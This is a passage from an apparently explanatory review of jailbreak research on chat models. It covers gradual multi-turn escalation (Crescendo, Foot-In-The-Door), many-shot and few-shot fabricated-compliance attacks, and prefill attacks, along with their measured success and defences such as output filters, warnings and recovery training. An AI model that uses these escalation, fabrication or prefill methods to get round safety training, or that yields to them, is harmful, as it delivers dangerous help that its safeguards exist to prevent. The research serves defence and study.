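The explanation might extend to fabricated replies. In the Enron experiment, the context already contained an assistant turn that accepted the special mode, so a refusal would have abruptly reversed that acceptance. But Wei and colleagues didn't test this, because they assumed an attacker who used a chat interface and couldn't alter earlier messages. In their experiments, the model had to write the words of agreement itself.

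Wei and colleagues also describe a second way for safety training to fail, "mismatched generalization", which would fit the Enron results just as well. Safety training covers far less varied text than the original training, so a model may understand an unusual request without having learned to refuse it. They demonstrated this with Base64, a code that represents text as strings of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 could read requests in this code and complied with 34% of them when the researchers also asked for coded answers. Conversations in which the assistant has already agreed to something improper may have been similarly rare in early safety training. If so, the model might comply because it had seldom been trained to refuse at that point, even without any strong pull towards consistency. Adding such conversations to the training data could help with that problem, but it would not remove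 a conflict between objectives.

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they had only indirect evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose their models' inner workings or training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two failure modes a "prominent hypothesis" and considers the specific reasons for many jailbreaks poorly understood. Researchers continue to build on the framework. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combines several attacks to test the idea of mismatched generalization. In 2023, Wei and colleagues also left open how effective jailbreaks would be over several rounds of conversation.

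## 2024: gradual escalation is measured and automated

In 2024 researchers began to measure how well multi-message jailbreaks work, a question Wei and colleagues had left open. Several researchers built on the foot-in-the-door effect, which psychologists have studied since 1966.

### The original foot-in-the-door experiments

*Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) reported two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In the first, a caller claiming to represent a consumers' group telephoned housewives picked at random from the directory. He asked one group to answer a few questions about household soaps, and went through the questions if they agreed. He made the same request of a second group but stopped once they had agreed, saying he was only lining up respondents. He told a third group about the survey but requested nothing. Three days later, all three groups got a call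 with a much larger request, to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to count and classify their household products. A control group got only this second call.

| First contact | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|
| Request to answer questions, then the questions | 52.8% |
| Request to answer questions, but no questions | 33.3% |
| Description of the survey only | 27.8% |
| None | 22% |

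In the second, more famous experiment, researchers asked residents to display a three-inch sign or sign a petition, for either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers, who didn't know which earlier request, if any, each household had received, asked to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for a week or more. Of the residents who had been asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 76% agreed, compared with 47% of those who had received one of the other three requests and under 20% of those who had received none.

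Textbooks often describe these as the rates among people who had agreed to the small request. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* points out that they include everyone who received the small request, even those who refused. In the telephone experiment, about two thirds of the women agreed to the survey, and none of the others later agreed to the large request. So nearly 80% of those who agreed to the survey and answered the questions must have agreed to the large request too. Comparing that 80% with the control group's 22% would be misleading, because women who agree to a survey are probably more obliging to begin with. Counting everyone keeps the comparison fair. The same problem affects jailbreak experiments, since the conversations that reach a fifth step tend to be the ones where the model was easy to persuade.

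The usual explanation is self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1967. According to Macmillan's *Compliance*, a textbook chapter, people who freely do something often adopt attitudes that match it. Someone who has put up a small sign may come to see herself as a person who supports good causes, and then act accordingly. This fits the finding that answering the questions had a larger effect than just agreeing to answer them. It also fits the 47% figure for people whose first request involved a different cause, a different task or both. The second request came from strangers, so residents weren't just trying to look consistent to someone they had already helped.

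The effect may be smaller than the doubling or tripling of compliance that the textbook says is common. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, 2020) reports that reviews tend to find small effects, and that nobody has obtained one as large as the original since. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 it worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

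### Wang and colleagues split up refused questions

In February 2024, *Foot In The Door* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applied this psychology to chat models. It draws on cognitive consistency theory, which holds that people try to reduce the tension they feel when their attitudes and actions conflict. Wang and colleagues argue that a harmful question creates a similar conflict in a model, between helping the user and following its safety rules, and that a jailbreak resolves the conflict in favour of answering. On this account, a persona prompt changes how the model sees itself, and a fictional setting changes how it sees the question.

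They then wrote a program that escalates automatically. It sends the target question first. If the model refuses, the program splits the question into smaller requests and sends those in order. It keeps each accepted request and its answer in the conversation, and splits any refused request again, up to three layers deep.

The researchers tried this with 60 harmful questions on eight models that were current in late 2023 and early 2024. They compared it with plain requests and with PAIR and GPTFuzzer, two programs that search for a single working prompt.

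| Model | Plain request | PAIR | GPTFuzzer | Gradual steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.0% | 63.3% | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4 | 5.0% | 56.7% | 46.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.0% | 53.3% | 46.7% | 95.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.7% | 38.3% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| ChatGLM2 6B | 15.0% | 60.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 5.0% | 51.7% | 88.3% | 93.3% |

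The average for gradual steps is 83.9%. The improvement over GPTFuzzer varies widely between models. It is one question out of 60 on GPT-3.5 and zero on ChatGLM2, whereas the two Claude models had completely resisted both of the other programs.

GPT-4 judged the replies, and an answer counted as a success even if it came with a safety warning. On 96 conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4 caught 99% of the real successes, but their accuracy figures imply that about one in eleven of the successes it reported was false.

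It is less clear whether the results support the psychological explanation. In the version Wang and colleagues tested, the steps built up a story, starting with its setting, then a villain and finally a plot containing the answer. Fiction was already a common way to disguise a request, so the story, rather than consistency, may explain some of the success. Asking for the plot alone did work less well than asking for the setting and the villain first, but the earlier requests also made the fiction more elaborate. Success also rose with the number of layers, but each extra layer gave the program more chances to try again, and some of the rewritten requests added a good purpose.

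The attack succeeded less often on hate speech and harassment than on the other kinds of question. Wang and colleagues suggest that such requests are hard to split into parts because they depend on emotional language, while technical questions divide easily. They also concede that psychology can't explain why meaningless strings of characters also jailbreak some models.

### How Crescendo works

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers described Crescendo, the best-known version of gradual escalation, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024). Russinovich and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

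A Crescendo conversation starts with a harmless general question related to the eventual goal. Each later message asks for a little more and refers to something the model has just written, for example by picking an item from its list or asking it to rewrite its answer in another form. If the model refuses, the user takes back the last message and tries a milder or differently worded one.

A user who wants a model to call him a jerk might first ask about the history of playful insults. If the third insult on the model's list is "jerk", he can ask for more detail about the third one, then ask the model to use it in a sentence about him, without ever typing the word himself.

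A provider could collect and block the popular persona prompts of 2023, but Crescendo has no fixed text to block because each follow-up message depends on the model's previous reply.

Russinovich and colleagues first tried it by hand, on ten tasks from categories such as misinformation, violence and illegal activities. They tested seven chat models, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B, with up to four attempts per task. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and model. In two of those successes, both with Gemini Pro, a filter in Google's app stopped the output after the model had complied. The inventors of a technique are presumably among its most skilful users, so these results show what was possible at the time but are a poor guide to an ordinary user's chances.

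They then automated the process with a program called Crescendomation. An attacking model, GPT-4, reads the target's latest reply and writes the next message. Other copies of GPT-4 judge whether the target has refused and whether it has completed the task. If the target refuses a message, the program deletes that message from the target's context, much as a ChatGPT user can edit a refused message, but keeps a record of it for the attacking model. It can do this up to ten times in a run.

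The judge's output sometimes stated that a reply completed the task but did not label it a success, on the grounds that doing so would violate safety rules. Russinovich and colleagues added a second judge to detect such contradictions and checked the highest-scoring replies by hand.

### The margin over earlier methods

For the main comparison, Russinovich and colleagues tested the versions of GPT-4 and Gemini Pro available at the time on 50 tasks from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They ran Crescendomation and three of the four rival methods ten times per task. "Average" below is the share of all runs that succeeded, and "at least once" is the share of tasks on which any run succeeded.

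| Method | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, at least once | Gemini Pro, average | Gemini Pro, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

The paper reports these results as a performance 29–61% higher on GPT-4 and 49–71% higher on Gemini Pro. These are not percentage points, although it is easy to read them that way. Each is the gap between Crescendo and another method, divided by Crescendo's own rate. For PAIR on GPT-4, the calculation is

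(56.2 − 40.0) / 56.2 = 0.29

Crescendo's lead was 16 to 34 percentage points on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 points on Gemini Pro. As a percentage of the other method's rate, which is what "higher" normally means, the increases were about 40% to 155% on GPT-4 and 95% to 244% on Gemini Pro.

Crescendo's lead over other methods shrinks when each gets ten tries, so an attacker who could keep trying would have gained less by choosing it than the averages suggest. With GPT-4, Crescendo succeeded at least once on 49 of the 50 tasks, against 43 for many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the context with made-up examples of compliance. On Gemini Pro, the Contextual Interaction Attack succeeded on 46 tasks and Crescendo on all 50.

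A single run of Crescendo can go through ten rounds and counts as a success if any reply completes the task, while a many-shot prompt gets only one reply per run. The researchers also had to rebuild many-shot jailbreaking because its inventors hadn't published their code, and they cut it from 128 examples to 100 on GPT-4. A better version might have scored higher. Chain of Attack's two columns are the same because the researchers ran it only with its default settings.

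A further test on GPT-4, using 100 tasks from another collection, HarmBench, gave similar results. Crescendo had an average success rate of 63.2%, compared with 38.9% for many-shot jailbreaking. It succeeded at least once on 91% of the tasks, compared with 70% for many-shot jailbreaking. Crescendo's advantage therefore isn't specific to AdvBench, although the comparison still depends on the researchers' own version of many-shot jailbreaking.

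The researchers also recorded the fewest turns the program needed to succeed at each of 15 tasks on each of five models. It needed five or fewer in 67 of these 75 combinations, so most of these attacks would have fit within Microsoft's strictest cap on Bing Chat, which allowed five questions per session.

In 13 of the combinations, however, the program succeeded with its first message. These successes involved no escalation, so they must be due to the wording of the opening request or the model's tendency to comply with it. With Claude 3, the program needed ten turns for one difficult task and seven for another. It never succeeded on three combinations, two of them with Llama 2 70B.

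Taking back refused messages helped mainly with difficult tasks. When the researchers turned this feature off for GPT-4, the attack still succeeded every time on one political misinformation task, but a hate speech task became much harder. Allowing twice as many rounds made up for only part of the loss.

### Why a filter that reads single messages misses it

Suppose a filter scores each user message for harm from 0 to 10 and blocks anything above 6. In the insult conversation, the question about the history of playful insults might score 1. A request for more about the third item might score 0, and so might a request to use it in a sentence. The last message doesn't show what "it" refers to, so the filter would have to read the model's earlier answer to find out.

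A stricter threshold wouldn't solve this. A student of English could send the same last message after a conversation about vocabulary, so any filter that blocked it without looking at the context would also block the student.

A small experiment by Russinovich and colleagues suggests that such wording can also get past a model's refusal training. They sent Llama 2 70B three messages in one conversation about swearing. The first asked about the history of English profanity, the second asked about the history of one swear word, and the third asked for a paragraph using "it". They estimated compliance from the probability that the model's reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", since replies starting with "I" were usually refusals.

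| Messages in the conversation | Estimated compliance with the last message |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| First, second and third | 99.9% |
| First, second and a third that names the word | under 1% |

The opening question made a large difference, even though it asked for nothing objectionable. But the effect vanished when the last message named the swear word. The model had already answered the same two questions, so it should have granted this version too if a tendency to stay consistent with earlier compliance were enough. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) presents the result as evidence that models comply more readily when led gradually. The result is also evidence that the form of the final request matters a great deal. The experiment used only one conversation and a rough measure of compliance, so it can't settle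 how gradual escalation and the form of the request combine. Other researchers tested the role of consistency more directly in 2025 and 2026.

Filtering the model's output is easier, because the harmful material eventually appears there. An output filter in Google's app caught the two Gemini Pro replies. Russinovich and colleagues warn that misinformation is hard to recognise even in the output, and that swapping letters for symbols can hide words from a filter.

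They also tested two defences that wrap every user message in a reminder to behave ethically. On GPT-4, both reduced the attack's success on some of the harder tasks but had little effect on others, such as political misinformation. Adding a reminder to a harmless-looking message gives the model no information about where the conversation is going. In July 2025, Russinovich and Salem wrote that output filters were the only defence they knew of against multi-turn jailbreaks. By then, providers were also developing classifiers that process whole conversations.

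The researchers had told OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic about Crescendo three months before publishing it. One of these companies, which they don't name, worked with them to improve its filters.

### People against defences tested on single prompts

By mid-2024, several research groups had published defences that reduced the success of known attacks almost to zero, but they had tested them mostly against automated attacks that use a single message. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues at UC Berkeley and the AI data company Scale AI asked experienced human testers to attack the same defences over several messages.

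The testers used a chat interface, without fabricated replies or prefill. Each had up to 30 minutes per task and did not see earlier attempts. A second person took over if the first only partly succeeded, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. GPT-4o made the final check.

The study tested four defences, all applied to Llama 3 8B Instruct, on 240 tasks from HarmBench. Three of the defences were open, so the researchers could also run six automated attacks against them. Even though a task counted as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded, the human testers did better by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points, depending on the defence.

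The fourth defence was a closed system called CYGNET. Its developers had reported that no automated attack succeeded against it, but the human testers succeeded on 70.4% of tasks. Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly because they come from different set-ups. Still, the human testers' success shows that the developers' result did not guarantee safety in conversation.

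CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than RR, a related defence, but the human testers broke CYGNET more often. A developer choosing between them by their scores on automated attacks would have picked the one that did worse against people.

The results don't show how much of this was due to using several messages. Human testers differ from automated attacks in skill as well as in the number of messages they send, and the study had no group of people limited to one message, a comparison Li, Han and colleagues propose for future work. They found that 91.6% of the successful HarmBench attempts used more than one turn, but a tester who succeeded with the fifth message might also have been able to succeed with only one.

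Only some of these conversations escalated gradually. The testers labelled each success with its main tactic. One tactic relied entirely on coaxing the model over several turns, but others involved disguising words or asking directly. Some conversations may have been long only because the tester tried one idea after another.

The researchers also tested a defence that tries to remove hazardous biological knowledge from a model. Human testers' success rate at recovering answers was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. The testers had no 30-minute limit this time and spent 240 hours in total, so this comparison favours them more than the HarmBench one does.

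After removing sensitive material, Li, Han and colleagues published 537 successful jailbreak conversations containing 2,912 user messages, an average of more than five per conversation. Developers could use them to test whether a defence holds up beyond the first message. The collection leaves out failed attempts, so it is less useful for estimating how often people succeed.

Crescendo would have been an obvious addition to the six automated attacks, but Li, Han and colleagues left it out because its code wasn't yet available. Their results therefore don't show whether people would still have outperformed a program that could also hold a conversation.

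### Foot-In-The-Door and its 94% average

*Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the psychological idea more explicitly than the others in the group. Its program first writes 12 requests that escalate from a harmless one to the full harmful request. It then sends them one at a time and keeps the accepted exchanges in the context.

If the model refuses a request, the program checks the model's previous answer. If that answer was more cautious than the request that prompted it, the program points out the mismatch and asks the model to revise the answer for consistency. Otherwise, the program inserts a new request halfway between the last accepted one and the refused one. The process takes about 16 calls to a model on average.

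The researchers tested it with 100 requests from the JailbreakBench collection and 80 from HarmBench. The table includes results for ReNeLLM, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, which rewrites a request and places it inside another task.

| Model | Foot-In-The-Door, JailbreakBench | Foot-In-The-Door, HarmBench | ReNeLLM, JailbreakBench | ReNeLLM, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 94% | 69% | 61% |
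| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 93% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen2 7B | 95% | 93% | 73% | 70% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 94% | 88% | 74% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 96% | 94% | 91% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 93% | 80% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% | 74% | 53% |

The paper's headline figure of 94% is the JailbreakBench average, and the HarmBench average is 91%. Five of the seven models tested are open models with seven or eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card, and the other two are from OpenAI. The researchers didn't test large models from other companies, such as Claude or Gemini, so we can infer little about them from these averages.

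GPT-4o was the most resistant model in the table on both collections. The paper's text lists higher rates for it, 93% and 90%, but the published averages match the table. Even 84% is a very high rate for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was then one of OpenAI's leading models.

The comparison also leaves out Crescendo, although Weng and colleagues discuss it as an earlier attack of the same kind. The table has no row for plain requests, so it doesn't show how many of the tasks these models would have done without an attack. GPT-4o judged all the replies, including its own.

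In the most informative test, the researchers kept the gradually escalating requests but removed the program's ways of recovering from a refusal. Escalation alone succeeded 59% of the time on Llama 3 8B, down from 98% and slightly below the 62% achieved by ReNeLLM, an existing method. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate fell from 92% to 75%. The recovery steps may help by restoring a smooth progression, as the researchers intend, but they also give the program extra attempts.

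Weng and colleagues also tested two shorter versions of the series. One kept only the last few requests, and the other kept early requests and then jumped to the final one. Keeping the last few worked better. This supports the idea that small increments help near the end, but it gives less support to the foot-in-the-door emphasis on a small first commitment. A model that has just answered a request close to the final one already has much of the relevant material in its context, whatever it answered at the start.

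Filters lowered the success rates only modestly. OpenAI's moderation filter reduced them by 3 to 8 percentage points, and with Llama Guard 3, a filter model from Meta, they were still between 78% and 84%. Weng and colleagues speculate that the conversations got past these filters because the harmfulness increased gradually. But unlike Crescendo, their series ends with an openly harmful request, so hiding the goal can't fully explain its success.

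Weng and colleagues also looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for signs of what they call "self-corruption". Over six requests, the model's internal representations of safety-related and harm-related words became more alike, and its attention to the harmful words decreased. These changes came before the clearest shift towards harmful replies. But the requests changed at every step, so the measurements may partly reflect the different wording. They describe this analysis as preliminary.

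In a final experiment, they took complete conversations that had worked on one model and gave them to a second. Conversations from Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 76% of the time on Mistral 7B and 70% on GPT-4o-mini, and those from GPT-4o-mini succeeded 85% of the time on Mistral 7B. The second model had granted none of the earlier requests, so every assistant turn in its context was a fabricated reply.

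## From 2024: many fabricated replies, and the first words of a reply

The conversations that Weng and colleagues moved from one model to another built up to the final request step by step. A client can also skip the build-up by filling the context with hundreds of fabricated exchanges on other subjects, or by writing the first words of the model's reply itself.

### A few examples of compliance

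In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from sample exchanges without further training. In October 2023, Wei, Wang and colleagues used it as a jailbreak in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. (They are not the group behind *Jailbroken*, whose first author is also called Wei.) They chose 20 harmful requests from AdvBench and used another attack to get a compliant answer to each from Vicuna 7B, a small open model. They then placed some of these requests and answers before a new harmful request and sent the whole text to the model they were testing.

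These are the success rates on AdvBench, from a 2024 revision of the paper:

| Fabricated examples | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | Qwen 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | did not fit | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | did not fit | did not fit | did not fit | 81% |

Five examples had almost no effect on GPT-4, but with 10 it complied nearly half the time. The three open models could take in only about 4,000 tokens, so the researchers could fit at most 10 or 15 examples. On HarmBench, GPT-4's compliance rate rose from 11% with no examples to 65% with 20.

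Wei, Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse as a defence, adding exchanges in which the assistant refuses. Two refusals cut the success of one automated attack on Llama 2 from 21% to zero. The refusals worked less well against examples of compliance. Vicuna complied with 87% of requests after ten such examples, and with 56% when two refusals came first.

The paper includes a simplified theory of why so few examples are enough. It treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, a harmful one with weight λ and a safe one with weight 1 − λ. Safety training makes λ very small but not zero. Suppose that each compliant answer in the context is at least e^Δ times as likely to come from the harmful source as from the safe one. Each example then multiplies the odds on the harmful source by at least that factor, so after k examples

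odds on the harmful source ≥ λ / (1 − λ) × e^(Δk)

With invented values of λ = 0.001 and Δ = 1, the odds pass 1 to 1 after seven examples. If more safety training made λ a thousand times smaller, they would pass 1 to 1 after 14, so an attacker would need only seven more examples.

The theory assumes that examples change only the weights, not what either source would write. It also implies that the model's behaviour approaches that of the harmful source exponentially fast as examples accumulate. Measurements published the following April showed that it does so more slowly.

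### Hundreds of examples

Early in 2023 a typical model could take in about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024 some could take in a million or more, according to Anthropic's post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). In the accompanying paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used the extra room for fabricated exchanges. They had a model without safety training write hundreds of compliant answers to harmful requests. They paired each request with its answer, shuffled the pairs, laid them out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and put the request they wanted answered at the end. Each exchange is a "shot", hence the name.

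The attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five exchanges when the requests involved violence, deception, discrimination or regulated goods. It worked consistently with 256, and the success rate was still rising at about 70,000 tokens, the longest prompts the researchers tried on these requests. Only about eight exchanges were enough to make Claude 2.0 answer harmless questions with insults more than half the time.

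The researchers also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B with yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. About 128 examples were enough to make every model give the undesirable answers. This result shows that the technique works on different companies' models, but not how much harm it could do with each, because claiming a nasty personality is a much milder failure than giving dangerous help.

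The examples did not have to cover the subject of the final request, as long as they were varied. When the final request involved deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. This matters because an attacker who wants dangerous information usually doesn't have any to put in the examples.

Anthropic briefed other AI developers before publishing. It argued that the technique was simple enough for others to discover soon anyway.

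### The power law

While nearly every attempt fails, counting successes says little about whether an attack is getting closer to working. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to particular harmful replies. They found that with n fabricated exchanges in the context, it followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n exchanges)] = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is the negative logarithm of the probability, averaged over many requests. It is zero when the model is certain to give the reply, and it grows as the reply becomes less likely. C sets the height at which the curve starts, since with one exchange the right side equals C + K. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls as the client adds exchanges. K is the level below which it never falls, however many exchanges there are. If K is zero, taking logarithms gives a straight line whose intercept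 is log C and whose slope is −α:

log(left side) = log C − α × log n

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0 for a one-word harmful answer. With 16 exchanges, the right side is 8 / √16 = 2, and the probability of the answer is e^(−2), or 13.5%. The table also shows how further training might change the curve, by doubling C or by halving α.

| Exchanges | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
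|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 1,024 | 77.9% | 60.7% | 24.3% |

Doubling C makes the model look thousands of times safer when the client uses one exchange, but the client can cancel the effect by using four times as many exchanges. Halving α makes no difference with one exchange, but with a thousand it helps much more than doubling C. A positive K would cap the probability no matter how many exchanges the client used. With K = 0.7, the cap in this example would be about 50%.

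Real replies are longer than one word, so any particular wording is far less likely. On the insult test, the left side of the curve was above 100, which means any exact reply is very unlikely, even when the model readily insults people. The curve shows how quickly examples shift the model, but it can't be converted into a success rate.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same kind of law for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a later model from a different company.

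### Larger models and further training

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family generally needed fewer examples, and their exponents were larger. In the invented case, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 would halve the number of exchanges needed to reach 36.8%, from 64 to 32. Anil and colleagues found this worrying because larger models can also do more harm. In their appendix, however, a formula in which size affects only the starting level, not the exponent, fitted the data well for an older family of models on two ordinary question-answering tests. That formula failed on the psychopathy questions. Size therefore seems to make models more responsive to examples on some tasks but not all.

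The researchers next tracked the curve while a model went through ordinary safety training, first on example answers and then with rewards. Both kinds raised the intercept, so the model became less likely to misbehave with few examples or none, but neither reduced the exponent.

Anthropic's researchers then trained a model on the attack itself, using conversations that contained up to ten fabricated exchanges and ended in a harmless answer. They also tried a version with rewards. Again the intercept rose and the exponent barely changed. Anthropic wrote that this "merely delayed the jailbreak". The trained model stopped benefiting from examples of good behaviour, presumably because it already behaved that way, but it kept learning from examples of bad behaviour.

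A delay could be enough for a model with a short context, but Anil and colleagues point out that combining the attack with another jailbreak lowers the intercept again. They also tested the model trained on example answers with no more than 30 exchanges, so any prediction for several hundred is an extrapolation from the fitted curve. They leave open that a different kind of training could do better.

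### The fall from 61% to 2%

Shortening the context window would prevent the attack entirely, but it would also stop everyone else from using long inputs, much as Microsoft's turn limit had cut off ordinary Bing conversations. Anil and colleagues instead tried changing the prompt before it reached the model. One defence, borrowed from Wei, Wang and colleagues, added examples of refusals before the prompt. Another added a warning about jailbreaks before and after the prompt.

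Against prompts with 205 fabricated exchanges, the examples of refusal lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, while the warnings lowered it to 2%. These figures cover only the deception category. The pattern was similar with shorter prompts.

The paper does not measure how much the warnings would harm ordinary use, and leaves that to future work. If warnings about manipulation surrounded every long document, a model might refuse harmless requests. According to Anthropic's post, the company's more successful methods classify the prompt as well as modify it, which could keep the warning out of most users' prompts. But a classifier would miss some attacks, and the 2% figure comes from a test of the warnings alone.

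Reminders had been less effective against Crescendo. The difference may be that a many-shot prompt contains hundreds of openly harmful exchanges that the warning can refer to.

### The first few tokens

A reply's probability is a product with one factor per token. Write x for a request, h for a reply that the model should not give, and h₁ for the first token of that reply. Then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

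Suppose a user asks to be called a jerk, and the model has a 0.001 probability of opening with "Sure" and a 0.9 probability of going on to the insult once it has. The chance of an insult by this route is 0.0009. If a client prefills "Sure", the chance rises to 0.9. A developer could make the model less likely to open with "Sure", without changing what it does next, and still get excellent results on any test in which the model writes its own opening.

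Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training had done roughly this, which they call shallow safety alignment. They worked with two open chat models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B, and the base versions of both, which had no safety training. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

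The chat models mostly refused in the same way. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers prefilled the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2's base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma's. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining rarely go on to help. In principle, safety training only had to teach the models to start with those words.

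To see whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model token by token. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 to write a harmful answer to each request. At every position in that answer, they gave both models the request and the answer so far, then compared the probabilities p and q that the two models assigned to each possible next token. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the models agree completely:

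D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(token) × log( p(token) / q(token) )

The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions resembled those of the model without safety training.

The researchers trace this to how developers train models. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway. When developers train with rewards instead, the model writes its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening for developers to penalise.

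The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because a chat model has also learned to answer as an assistant, which could change how its replies begin. Testing what happens after a harmful opening is more direct.

### Success by length of prefill

Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama 2 7B Chat with the first tokens of the harmful answers. Without a prefill, the model answered none of the 330 requests harmfully. The right-hand column shows the same model after safety recovery training, the remedy they devised.

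| Prefilled tokens | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, and going from 20 to 40 made almost no difference, as would be expected if the model's resistance depended mostly on its opening words. But even with 40 tokens of a harmful answer in place, the original model avoided a harmful continuation 43% of the time, so its training had some effect beyond those opening words.

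In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) combined prefill with a written prompt to attack Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported success on all 50 of their test requests for each model, with GPT-4 as judge. Anthropic has since withdrawn the API's prefill feature from its newer models.

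The same account helps explain attacks in which the client writes no part of the reply. Some automated attacks, such as GCG, search for a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. An attacker can also use settings that make the output more random and sample many replies until one doesn't start with a refusal.

### Training models to recover

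Recovery training teaches a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. Each example has a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. In a harmless version, the answer might start with "Sure, you're a" and then switch to "I'd rather not insult you." The text is deliberately incoherent, since neither people nor models would normally write such examples for the training data.

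Qi and colleagues used 256 such examples, along with ordinary instructions paired with the original model's own answers, so that the model would not change its behaviour elsewhere. The training minimised

0.2 × average of [−log P(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)] + 0.8 × average of [−log P(original answer | ordinary instruction)]

Half the time k was zero, which is standard refusal training. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

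Prefill attacks then succeeded less than 5% of the time. A repeat of the token-by-token comparison showed that the model now kept differing from its base model much further into a harmful answer. Its usefulness hardly changed. In a standard comparison, judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

Other attacks also succeeded less often. GCG's success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the researchers' own requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. The success rate of sampling at unusual settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. But someone able to retrain the model on harmful examples could still undo its safety training.

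The experiment tested one small model that had already finished its safety training. The test prefills were at most 40 tokens long, shorter than the longest ones used in recovery training, so the results don't show how the model would handle a harmful prefill of several hundred tokens.

Retraining attacks gave further evidence that a reply's first tokens matter. When the researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. The model's predictions changed most over the first few tokens. In a longer run, the share reached 88.9%, but it reached only 4.6% when the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's predictions, strongest over the first five tokens.

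### Prefill after 2024

Newer models did not necessarily do better. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that Llama 3.1 could refuse every request made with popular attacks such as GCG and PAIR, yet remain extremely vulnerable to prefill. A developer who tested only the text in users' messages would have missed this vulnerability.

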